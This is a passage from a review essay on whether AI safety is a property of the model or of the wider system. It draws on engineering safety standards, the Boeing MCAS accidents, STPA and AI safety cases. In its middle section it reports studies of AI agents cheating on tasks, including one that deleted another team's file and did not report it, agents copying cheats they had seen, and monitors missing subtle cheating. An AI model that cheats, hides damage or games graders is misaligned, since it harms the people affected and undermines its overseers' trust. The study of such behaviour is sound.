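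Kroll and colleagues prefer a wider definition than any of these. Their "AI system" includes data pipelines and user interfaces, as well as procurement, the incentives of individuals and institutions, and "political-economic forces". Under EASA's definition, the shop's engineers could put the search software inside the constituent or leave it out, but the employee would be outside either way. For Kroll and colleagues, the employee is part of the AI system, and so is any pressure from managers to approve refunds quickly. Legislators have also written definitions, and they did not simply copy the engineers'.

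### Does safety belong to the model or the system?

If "the AI" can mean so many things, the question "is the AI safe?" is ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that with a few exceptions nobody can answer it for a model alone. Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, so email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses are better defences.

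They also suggest that people keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. Companies could check a model before release and would be liable only if its safety guarantees failed. If safety depends on context, responsibility for misuse becomes, in their words, "extremely messy".

Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the study of industrial disasters. Accidents can happen even when no component has failed, so testing components cannot establish that a system is safe. They consider most of what AI developers test, including fairness and alignment scores and resistance to disturbed inputs, to be properties of a component. They think good results on these tests are necessary for safety but not enough to establish it.

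They also warn about *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. Treating such a model as one component hides the problem of interactions without removing it, because the single name covers "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion." Listing the two deadlocked flight computers as one component likewise hid their interaction failure but left it in the aircraft.

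The obvious reply is that a model brings some dispositions to every system that uses it. If a model tends to fake test results, a hospital and a bank that install it will both have the problem, however different their other software is. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, answers Narayanan and Kapoor on practical grounds, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Singhal thinks that current safety rules focus far too much on the model, but gives another reason to care about it. In most institutions, several people contribute to an important decision and can catch each other's mistakes. A model does much of that work with a single set of weights, so an error in the weights appears everywhere the model runs unless a later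 check catches it.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and say that their argument applies "less strongly" to other problems, including reward hacking. They also accept that a developer should train a model to refuse some requests in any context, such as requests for sexual images of children. Kroll and colleagues don't deny that a better model can prevent accidents. The two sides still disagree about how much of an AI's bad behaviour comes from the model and how much from its surroundings. That is partly an empirical question, and cheating is a good case to study because it is where Narayanan and Kapoor concede the most.

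### Twenty models and one test

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published a comparison that seems to support the model side. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of 20 models a cheating score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. An *agent* here is a model that works through a task by using tools. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

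| Model | Developer | Cheating score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told the news site TechCrunch that someone who hosts an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for their own employees will want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in by default. His remark appears in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. Someone hosting the model gets the weights but not the filters and monitoring that a developer may run around its own service, so what is in the weights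 matters more.

Whether the scores describe the models depends on what else differed between the runs. OpenAI calls the setup around a model that lets it act a *harness*, and says it can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information or recovers from mistakes. Gray Swan's overview of the tracker describes the score and the number of scenarios but not the harness, so we can't tell from it whether all 20 models ran in the same one. Some other tests do specify the harness. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) ran many models through programming problems in one harness, the basic agent that comes with a testing tool called Inspect.

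A difference in scores that is too large to be chance comes from the models if they all used the same harness. If the harness varied, each score measures a model and its harness together, and nobody can divide the credit or blame between them without more tests.

Surroundings can have large effects too, so the size of the gap doesn't settle the matter. The strictest prompt in Kouremetis's experiment cut cheating to about a quarter, a bigger proportional change than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed what agents could see of their teammates' work. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Vaid didn't retrain anything, so the two groups were the same at the narrowest boundary and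 differed in what they had read.

Still, harnesses probably don't explain most of Gray Swan's range. If they varied, it was most likely because each developer's models ran in that developer's own software. But Google's models alone scored from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the two Claude models differ by ten percentage points. Google may have improved its software between Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4, but that alone seems unlikely to account for such a large drop. The model probably makes a big difference to how often an agent cheats, at least on these tasks. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly due to chance.

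An average over scenarios can also hide how a model's behaviour depends on context. A model that cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 8%, the same as a model that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be safe for a buyer whose work resembled the other 23 scenarios, but useless for one whose work resembled those two. For that model, Narayanan and Kapoor would be largely right that we must name a context before asking about safety, even though its disposition to cheat is in the weights.

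Test results may also depend on which boundary the test used. Outside testers normally reach a closed model through its maker's service, which may add instructions or filters, but they can run an open-weight model without any. A test of both kinds may therefore compare a model plus filters with bare weights, even if the tester's own software is identical for both. Faisal gives scores of 16.6% to 44.1% for the four open-weight models, which were worse than most of the closed ones. Instructions or filters added to the closed models could account for some of that gap.

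Deciding what counts as cheating also adds a component to the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a language model read each run in its evaluations and label any cheating. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor misses subtle cheating more often than crude cheating, a model that cheats subtly will look better than it is.

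Finally, a behaviour score doesn't measure motive. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. It could score as well on a test like Gray Swan's as a model that never thought of cheating. But the two might behave quite differently in the online shop if nobody checked the refunds.

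## How do safety standards divide a system?

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical devices have to divide a system into components long before they can know whether the division is a good one. Safety standards prescribe a procedure for drawing the lines between components, recording them and giving somebody a duty on each side, but they don't specify where the correct lines are. Engineers then usually analyze the system with two methods, both of which take the list of components as given.

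### Working up and working down

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, starts with a list of every component. The analyst writes down each way a component could fail, then traces the effect of each failure on neighbouring components and on the whole system. *Fault tree analysis*, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for a missile launch system, works in the opposite direction, starting from one harmful event. The analyst asks what could directly cause that event, then asks the same about each cause until only failures of single components remain.

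Suppose a car brakes by itself for pedestrians. It has two cameras, each with its own neural network, and either network can trigger the brakes through a shared controller. Part of the FMEA might look like this:

| Component | How it fails | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Misses a pedestrian | None, if network 2 detects the pedestrian |
| Network 2 | Misses a pedestrian | None, if network 1 detects the pedestrian |
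| Either network | Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | The car brakes suddenly, and the car behind may hit it |
| Brake controller | Ignores a command | The car doesn't brake |

The top of the fault tree is "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". This happens if the controller fails to act on the command *or* if no command arrives, which requires network 1 *and* network 2 to miss the pedestrian. The analyst adds probabilities at an "or" (a good approximation when they are small) and multiplies them at an "and". If each network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the controller fails to act on 1 command in 100,000, then both networks miss 1 pedestrian in a million, and the car fails to brake 11 times in a million. The controller accounts for ten of those failures, so an engineer using this tree would work on the controller.

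FMEA normally examines one failure at a time, which is why a missed pedestrian is twice rated harmless in the table. It also starts from failed components, so it could easily overlook the online shop's mistaken refund, in which each component may have met its specification. Analysts using STPA, a newer method, look for unsafe commands whether or not anything has failed. A fault tree can combine failures, but multiplying their probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, which drawing them as separate boxes doesn't guarantee.

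### When separate boxes fail together

In a *common cause failure*, one event or root cause makes several components fail. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of a manual for engineering software, distinguishes this from a *cascading failure*, in which one component's failure makes others fail.

Let p be the probability that one channel fails when needed, and let β be the share of its failures whose cause also disables the other channel. Then:

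P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and a tenth of the failures share a cause, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the probability calculated from the fault tree. With this correction, the car fails to brake about 111 times in a million demands. The networks account for about 101 of those failures, so the engineer who worked on the controller chose the wrong component.

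Adding a third channel makes the car little safer if a shared cause can disable all three. If the channels failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion demands, but with the shared cause, they still fail together about once in 10,000. Cutting shared causes from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would help more. With two channels, that cut helps about as much as making each channel ten times more reliable.

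Training data is an obvious shared cause of failure for two neural networks. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that machine learning tends to favour common cases and make more mistakes in rarer ones. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 100 is pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and the training data contains hardly any such scenes. Each network misses a tenth of these pedestrians and none of the others, so each misses 1 in 1,000 of all pedestrians. Even if the networks' mistakes are independent within each kind of scene, both networks miss 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of all pedestrians, which is 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 that the drawing implies, because the same scenes are hard for both networks.

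Programs written separately by people can also fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different teams had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

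Even a single component's estimated failure probability may be doubtful. Kroll and colleagues warn against accepting a manufacturer's low figure as given, partly because such figures tend to assume proper maintenance. An analyst who multiplies several of them together may get a very small number that fits the design better than the actual product.

### Cars: lines, levels and assumptions

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, begins with an *item*. An item is a system, or a combination of systems, that performs a function the whole vehicle needs, such as emergency braking. Engineers write an *item definition* that describes what the item does, where its boundary is and how it interacts with other items and the environment. They update the definition after each stage of the work, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle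 International.

Engineers then look for hazards in the item's behaviour, before deciding which component might cause them. They score each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means people would find the event hard to control). The standard combines the scores in a table, which amounts to adding them. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the most demanding, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

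Unwanted braking on a motorway might score 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If engineers judge that many drivers behind could not avoid a collision, controllability is 3 and the level is D. If they judge that at least 90 percent could avoid one, controllability is 2 and the level is C, so an assumption about people outside the item reduces the work required on it.

ISO (2018) divides an item into systems, systems into components, and components into hardware parts and software units. It calls anything below the item an "element". A system must connect at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator, and a software unit is the smallest piece that engineers can test by itself. This definition works well for ordinary code, but a neural network with a hundred million weights may be a single unit, because engineers would learn very little from testing a few weights alone.

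Engineers may split a safety requirement between two elements. A level D requirement can become two requirements at level B, or one at C and one at A. The standard calls this "ASIL decomposition", although it divides a requirement, not a system. This can save a lot, but engineers must show that the two elements are sufficiently independent. The second edition gives more guidance on analysing dependent failures (ISO, 2018). The two pedestrian detectors would be poor candidates for a split if they were trained on the same data, even if the diagram showed them as separate components. A split between a camera and a radar would be easier to justify.

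The standard also lets suppliers who don't know where their product will be used develop it as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier states *assumptions of use* and shows that the element is safe if they hold. For example, a supplier of a pedestrian detector might assume a camera height of 1.2 to 1.6 metres. A truck maker that mounts the camera at 2.5 metres has a duty to compare this assumption with the truck, and either move the camera or show that the detector still works. If nobody did so, an investigator can identify the interface, the missing check and the company responsible for it, which is probably the greatest advantage of dividing a system by procedure.

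An unwritten assumption gives no such help. Assumptions can also be circular. The detector's supplier might assume that a driver-monitoring system keeps the driver attentive, while the monitor's supplier assumes that the detector will warn of danger in time for an inattentive driver to react. Both products could meet their specifications and still fail to protect the pedestrian, much as Abadi and Lamport's two processes could each wait forever for the other to change.

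Suppliers often reuse software that was not written with ISO 26262 in mind. Under PAS 8926, a draft specification from ISO, engineers classify such software, analyse the impact of using it and, for one class, evaluate whether it is suitable.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* describes plans to adapt the software requirements to machine learning and add guidance on training data. UL expected publication in 2027, but Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) puts it in the second quarter of 2028. Until then, carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800 for AI elements and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise from an inadequate function without any malfunction.

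### Medical software: how small is a unit?

IEC 62304, a 2006 standard for medical device software amended in 2015, defines a software system as the whole program, a software item as any identifiable part of it, and a software unit as an item that is not divided further. The standard is unusually explicit that the manufacturer decides how small the items and units should be.

How a manufacturer divides its software into items affects how much work it has to do under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software. The standard has three safety classes, from A, where the software can't cause an unacceptable risk of injury, to C, where it could contribute to death or serious injury. Each item inherits the class of the larger item it belongs to, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower one. For example, an insulin pump's software might calculate doses and also draw a graph of past doses.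 If the manufacturer treats this software as one item, all of it is in class C. If the manufacturer separates the graph and shows that a fault in it can't affect the dose, the graph may go in class A, which doesn't require detailed design or unit testing.

The lower class is reasonable only if the components are actually separate. A graph program that shares memory with the dose calculator could still corrupt a dose, even if the diagram shows them as separate. And if patients use the graph to decide on extra doses, it may need a high class even with perfect separation.

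Under the standard, a manufacturer classifying software must assume that it will fail. The manufacturer can argue for a lower class based on the consequences of failure or on protection outside the software, but not by claiming that a fault is very unlikely.

### Aircraft: functions before equipment

Aircraft makers follow two companion documents from SAE International, an engineering society. ARP4754B covers developing aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A covers assessing their safety. Both date from December 2023. Engineers start with the functions the aircraft must perform, such as slowing down on the runway. They ask what would happen if the aircraft lost a function or performed it at the wrong time, and grade the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. They allocate the function to systems only after this grading, and then allocate the systems' requirements to equipment and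 software.

One reason to start with functions rather than equipment is that the severity of losing a function doesn't depend on how many devices perform it. If engineers started with the equipment, they might rate each device as unimportant because another could take over, and never consider what happens if all of them stop. Another reason is that functions and devices don't correspond one to one. Up to four computers share control of an A320's elevators, and each does other jobs as well.

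The grade determines how rare the failure must be. Common limits are once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, once in 10 million for a hazardous one and once in a billion for a catastrophic one. As the design takes shape, engineers use fault trees to derive limits for the equipment from these. They later use FMEA, which starts from the failures of individual parts, to provide evidence that the equipment meets its limits.

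Analysts also search for common causes of failure, partly by dividing the aircraft by location. In a *zonal analysis*, they check each compartment for parts that are close together. Hydraulic pipes may belong to separate systems on the functional diagram but run through the same part of the tail, where debris from one engine could cut them all, as happened to a United Airlines DC-10 in 1989. The standards therefore use more than one division, which is sensible if, as Wimsatt argued, good divisions of the same system can conflict.

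A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing a separate process standard for AI, ARP6983. It is meant to supplement the existing process, so engineers would still start from the aircraft's functions.

### MCAS, piece by piece

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an analysis can go wrong even under a procedure like this. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated when a sensor indicated a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either could trigger MCAS.

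On October 29, 2018, and March 10, 2019, one sensor gave a false high reading soon after take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, examines how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. Pilots had tested it in a simulator.

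The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and Boeing used them for all its models.

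In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, without simulating the cause. This was a reasonable test of one component's effect. But on the accident flights, a false sensor reading also set off a device that shakes the control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots faced several problems at once, while the test pilots had faced only one. The first aircraft to crash had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew survived by switching off the electric trim, though only after MCAS had activated several times. According to the NTSB, the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

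The most specific assumption was about how quickly pilots would respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traces it to guidance for test flights, which often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. On the accident flights, the first automatic movement lasted nine or ten seconds, enough to move the stabilizer about two and a half degrees. The panel found no studies supporting the FAA's figures, and cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. Boeing also had contrary evidence from a simulator test, discussed in the House Transportation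 Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

For rarer conditions outside normal flight, Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", with a probability limit of 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed probability of being in such conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the guidance gave the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing test flights, not for this calculation. The multiplication also treats the two events as independent, although MCAS pushes the nose down and could itself take the aircraft out of normal flight.

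### What the piecemeal assessment missed

The 737 MAX was a modified version of an older aircraft, so the certification rules concentrated on each change and the areas it affected. MCAS was one of the changes. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside this scope because they hadn't changed and MCAS didn't affect them. But the connection that mattered was the sensors' effect on MCAS. The panel recommended that regulators also consider "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

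Boeing's analysis of multiple failures covered the sensors only in what seemed the worst case, with one sensor dead and the other wrong. Boeing already considered this case catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. The new danger came from a fault that looked milder, with one sensor wrong and the other working.

MCAS was also described in pieces. No document assessed it as a complete function, and parts of the analysis came from the previous 737. The FAA had some information about MCAS, but it was so fragmented and spread across such disconnected groups that its implications were hard to recognise. Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots on separate sheets rather than in its requirements database, and the panel saw no obvious process for checking that those assumptions remained valid.

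They needed checking because MCAS changed during development. An earlier version had flown on a military tanker, which was partly why Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on the tanker was sufficient evidence. The first version for the 737 MAX worked only at high speed. Boeing extended it to low speed in Revision D of the requirements and certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The NTSB reports that Boeing did have pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after the extension, but they left the classification unchanged.

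Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the edition then in force, which called for a complete assessment of MCAS as a function. The panel found numerous places where Boeing's process didn't meet the standard's objectives. But Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules on which requirements applied to a modified aircraft, and the unsupported reaction times came from the FAA's own guidance, so a manufacturer that complied more carefully could still have relied on a four-second reaction time.

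The records did help after the accidents, because Boeing had numbered its revisions and the panel could tell which version the last safety analysis covered. Kroll and colleagues call this *traceability*, the ability to track a system's behaviour back to requirements and decisions, and consider it valuable for investigating failures. But they warn that documentation can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from the accounting scholar Michael Power. The sheets of assumptions could have prevented the accidents only if somebody had gone back to them when MCAS changed.

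### When the specification is a pile of data

Machine learning makes some assumptions harder to check. Engineers normally write a specification for each component and later test the component against it. The National Academies point out that the specification of a learned component is, in effect, its set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete, and engineers have to assume that the component will respond sensibly to inputs between the examples.

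The National Academies recommend keeping the usual process but changing what goes into it. Engineers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a crossing in the rain, and specify the amount and variety of training data for each scenario and component. They would also set an accuracy target for each component by weighing the cost of more data against that of handling the component's errors elsewhere in the design. The acceptable error rate for a component therefore depends on which of its errors the other components can catch.

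Each learned component would have a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to trust. Another detector would check whether the whole system is still in the conditions it was designed for. But these detectors may themselves depend on machine learning and make mistakes. Engineers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they have thought of, and must assume that future ones will be similar. The National Academies say that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Unlike the height of a camera on a truck, how well a test set represents objects that nobody has seen yet can't be measured.

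They also want a separate team to collect the test data, and suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, because agreement between the teams would suggest that the requirements are valid. This should catch many mistakes, although Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and their programs still failed on the same inputs. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they don't account for rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

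### Safety cases for frontier AI

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. In principle, a safety case could overcome the kind of fragmentation that hid MCAS, because it has to connect the evidence about each component to a claim about the whole system.

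Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that the frontier AI versions do this. Their main objection is to the timing. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Frontier AI safety cases mostly argue, after a model has been built, that tests have found nothing that makes it too dangerous to release. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft's safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout its development rather than from a test flight without a crash.

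They also object to dividing the argument itself. A proposal by other researchers includes a separate "pretraining safety case", covering the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. Feakins and colleagues think this would split up a process whose stages affect each other. For example, dangerous knowledge of chemistry may enter through the pretraining data, and later training may suppress it only partly, leaving filters to catch the rest. Each stage might look acceptable if its assessors assumed that the next one would deal with any remaining danger.

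Some division of the argument is probably unavoidable. The example from Feakins and colleagues has separate branches for development, deployment and the period afterwards. It is distinctive because all the branches support one claim at the top, and because the argument is meant to stay in use as the system changes. AI developers must rely on tests more than aircraft makers do, because they can't design a model's behaviour in the way an engineer designs a wing. But they do choose the data, the training methods and the safeguards, and a safety case could record why.

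Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its authors had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about identified risks, starting from the beginning. Greenblatt may be criticising much the same thing that they call paper safety.

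A safety case for a model would also need assumptions of use, since the developer can't know every product that will contain the model. A developer might argue that a model can safely approve small refunds as long as the policy documents it receives are current. The online shop would need to know about this condition, and somebody there would have to check it whenever the policy changed, which was nobody's job in the case of the $300 coat.

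## How does moving the boundary change the hazards found?

Failure mode analysis and fault trees look for components that fail, so they can easily miss an accident in which every component works. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from the coast of Washington state, where car ferries connect the islands. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries moved the cars this way, so one day the cars wouldn't start when they reached port, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

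The hazard appears only when the system boundary includes both the car and the ferry. An engineer who analysed only the car would find that the device did what its makers intended, and one who analysed only the ferry would find nothing wrong.

### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built a theory of accidents around cases like this. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that safety is a property of a system and not of its components. Engineers can find a machine's weight by weighing its pieces separately and adding up the results, but they can't assess its safety this way, because safety depends on how the components affect each other. Leveson calls properties that depend on these interactions *emergent*.

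Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. But the sensors also gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were normal for such legs, and the software responded to them as its requirements specified. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the requirements left out the signals because the software wasn't meant to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to even out the processor's load.

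Ladkin would count the requirements as a component, and they left out information the software needed. But Leveson's practical point doesn't depend on how we list the components. The spacecraft would have crashed in the same way even with more reliable legs and software.

Reliability can work against safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

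Where the analyst draws the boundary also affects who gets the blame. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software didn't reproduce this, so the pilots braked harder and for longer. An analyst who considered only the pilots and the pedals might punish the pilots, retrain them or buy stronger pedals. If the boundary also includes the software, the best remedy is to change the software, and the pilots deserve little blame.

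### The four steps of STPA

In Leveson's accident model, people, software and organisations control a process to keep it within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. She built a hazard analysis method, STPA, on this model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. One is a model from a Dutch hospital that predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The hospital was running the model in the background, without letting doctors act on its output.

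The analyst begins with the *losses* to prevent, which can involve anything the people affected value. For the sepsis model, these include a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damaged reputations and loss of privacy. The analyst then chooses a system boundary and lists the hazards inside it, such as a doctor diagnosing sepsis too late. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard. An analyst who writes "brake failure" will probably think about brakes and overlook other reasons a car might not stop.

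The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. A doctor controls a baby's treatment by ordering tests and prescribing drugs, and gets feedback from test results and alarms. Each controller has a *process model*, which for a doctor is what the doctor believes about the baby's condition.

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

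- The controller doesn't take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes the action when it is harmful.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

A doctor might fail to order a blood test for a baby with sepsis, order one for a healthy baby, or order it too late. The fourth possibility, stopping too soon or continuing too long, doesn't apply to a single order, but it would apply to a course of antibiotics.

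Finally, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, the reasons someone might take an unsafe action. For example, the alarm may never have reached the doctor, or the doctor may have stopped trusting it after many false alarms. Engineers can then write a requirement to address each scenario. Because a broken component is only one possible reason, the analyst can also find cases where a doctor ignores a working alarm.

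Even after fixing the boundary, the analyst can draw the control structure in more than one way. Rismani and colleagues drew two versions for the sepsis model, and the software could be the same in both. In one, doctors are free to ignore the alarm, so it is only feedback and the doctors are at the top of the diagram. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to follow the alarm, so the warning system is above them because it constrains what they do.

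### Functions instead of components

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed an alternative, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which the analyst describes functions instead of components. A function is something that has to get done, such as "measure the baby's heart rate" or "decide whether to test". The analyst describes each function by its input, its output, what must be true before it can start, the resources it uses, its timing and what controls it. The output of one function may be an input or a resource for another.

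The analyst then asks how each function varies in everyday work and whether several ordinary variations could combine to create a hazard. A nurse on a busy ward might record a heart rate an hour late. The model would then calculate a risk score from old data, and a doctor in a hurry might take the score as current. All of this happens on ordinary days, usually without harming anyone.

FRAM avoids some arguments about components, since "measure the heart rate" is the same function whether a nurse or a machine does it. But the analyst still must choose which functions to include. Functions at the edge of the description are *background functions*, which the analyst treats as steady. If "update the model" is one of them, the analysis won't show what happens when an update goes wrong. STPA has the same limitation, and Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a system is "an abstraction conceived by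 the analyst".

### Rules for drawing the boundary

Leveson and Thomas recommend putting whatever the system's designers have some control over inside the system boundary. For a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material would be inside the boundary and the wind outside it.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the same advice for AI, using the example of predictive policing, in which a model predicts where crime will happen. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have patrolled the first more heavily, so their records show 60 arrests there and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records will predict 60 and 40. If the police divide their patrols in that proportion and arrests follow patrols, next year's records will show 60 and 40 again, and the model will look perfectly accurate when tested alone. If the police instead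 send 80 percent of patrols to the first district, the records will show 80 and 20, and retraining the model on them will widen the gap in its predictions.

Engineers have proposed many ways to make a model's outputs fairer. Dobbe objects that these methods can't prevent discrimination that comes from how officers use the predictions and from the data their arrests produce. The boundary should therefore include where the data comes from and where the police use the tool.

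This example also shows how vague "some control" is. A software company can't make officers less biased, but it can choose its data, restrict how customers use the tool, or refuse to sell it to a particular police force. Dobbe accepts that designers won't control everything that matters and concludes that the analysis must also cover the institutions around the system, so that someone is responsible for the rest.

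Dobbe makes a similar argument about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an automated system to classify families by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. An analysis that ended at the risk score would leave out what a false accusation does to a family. An analysis that included the families could have led to a requirement for a proper way to contest the decision.

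Rismani and colleagues add two criteria to that of the designers' control: how much information the analyst has about each part of the system, and the purpose of the analysis, which may depend on regulations. The information criterion is practical, since nobody can analyse a process they know nothing about, but it is risky because the least understood parts of a system may be the most dangerous. For their study of software that generates images from text, they chose the stages with the most publicly available information. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a company that applied the same rule to itself could leave a stage out of its safety analysis by documenting it badly.

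### What three boundaries found in three systems

Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for each of their systems and found different hazards within each. For the sepsis model, they drew the first around the preparation of the training data. The data might include measurements that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease, and would then be useless as an early warning. The second boundary was around the model's development, where one hazard was an output that doctors couldn't interpret. The third was around its use in the clinic, where a doctor might misunderstand the output, give antibiotics to a baby who didn't need them, or diagnose sepsis too late.

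The contrast was sharper for an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Researchers in Canada were developing a learning algorithm to set the doses. When the analysts drew the boundary around the device, the hazards were too much insulin and too little. They found 17 unsafe control actions, all functional faults such as a wrong dose or an inaccurate glucose reading. When they drew the boundary around the patient's care, they also found that caregivers might misread the device's alerts and doctors might prescribe it to unsuitable patients.

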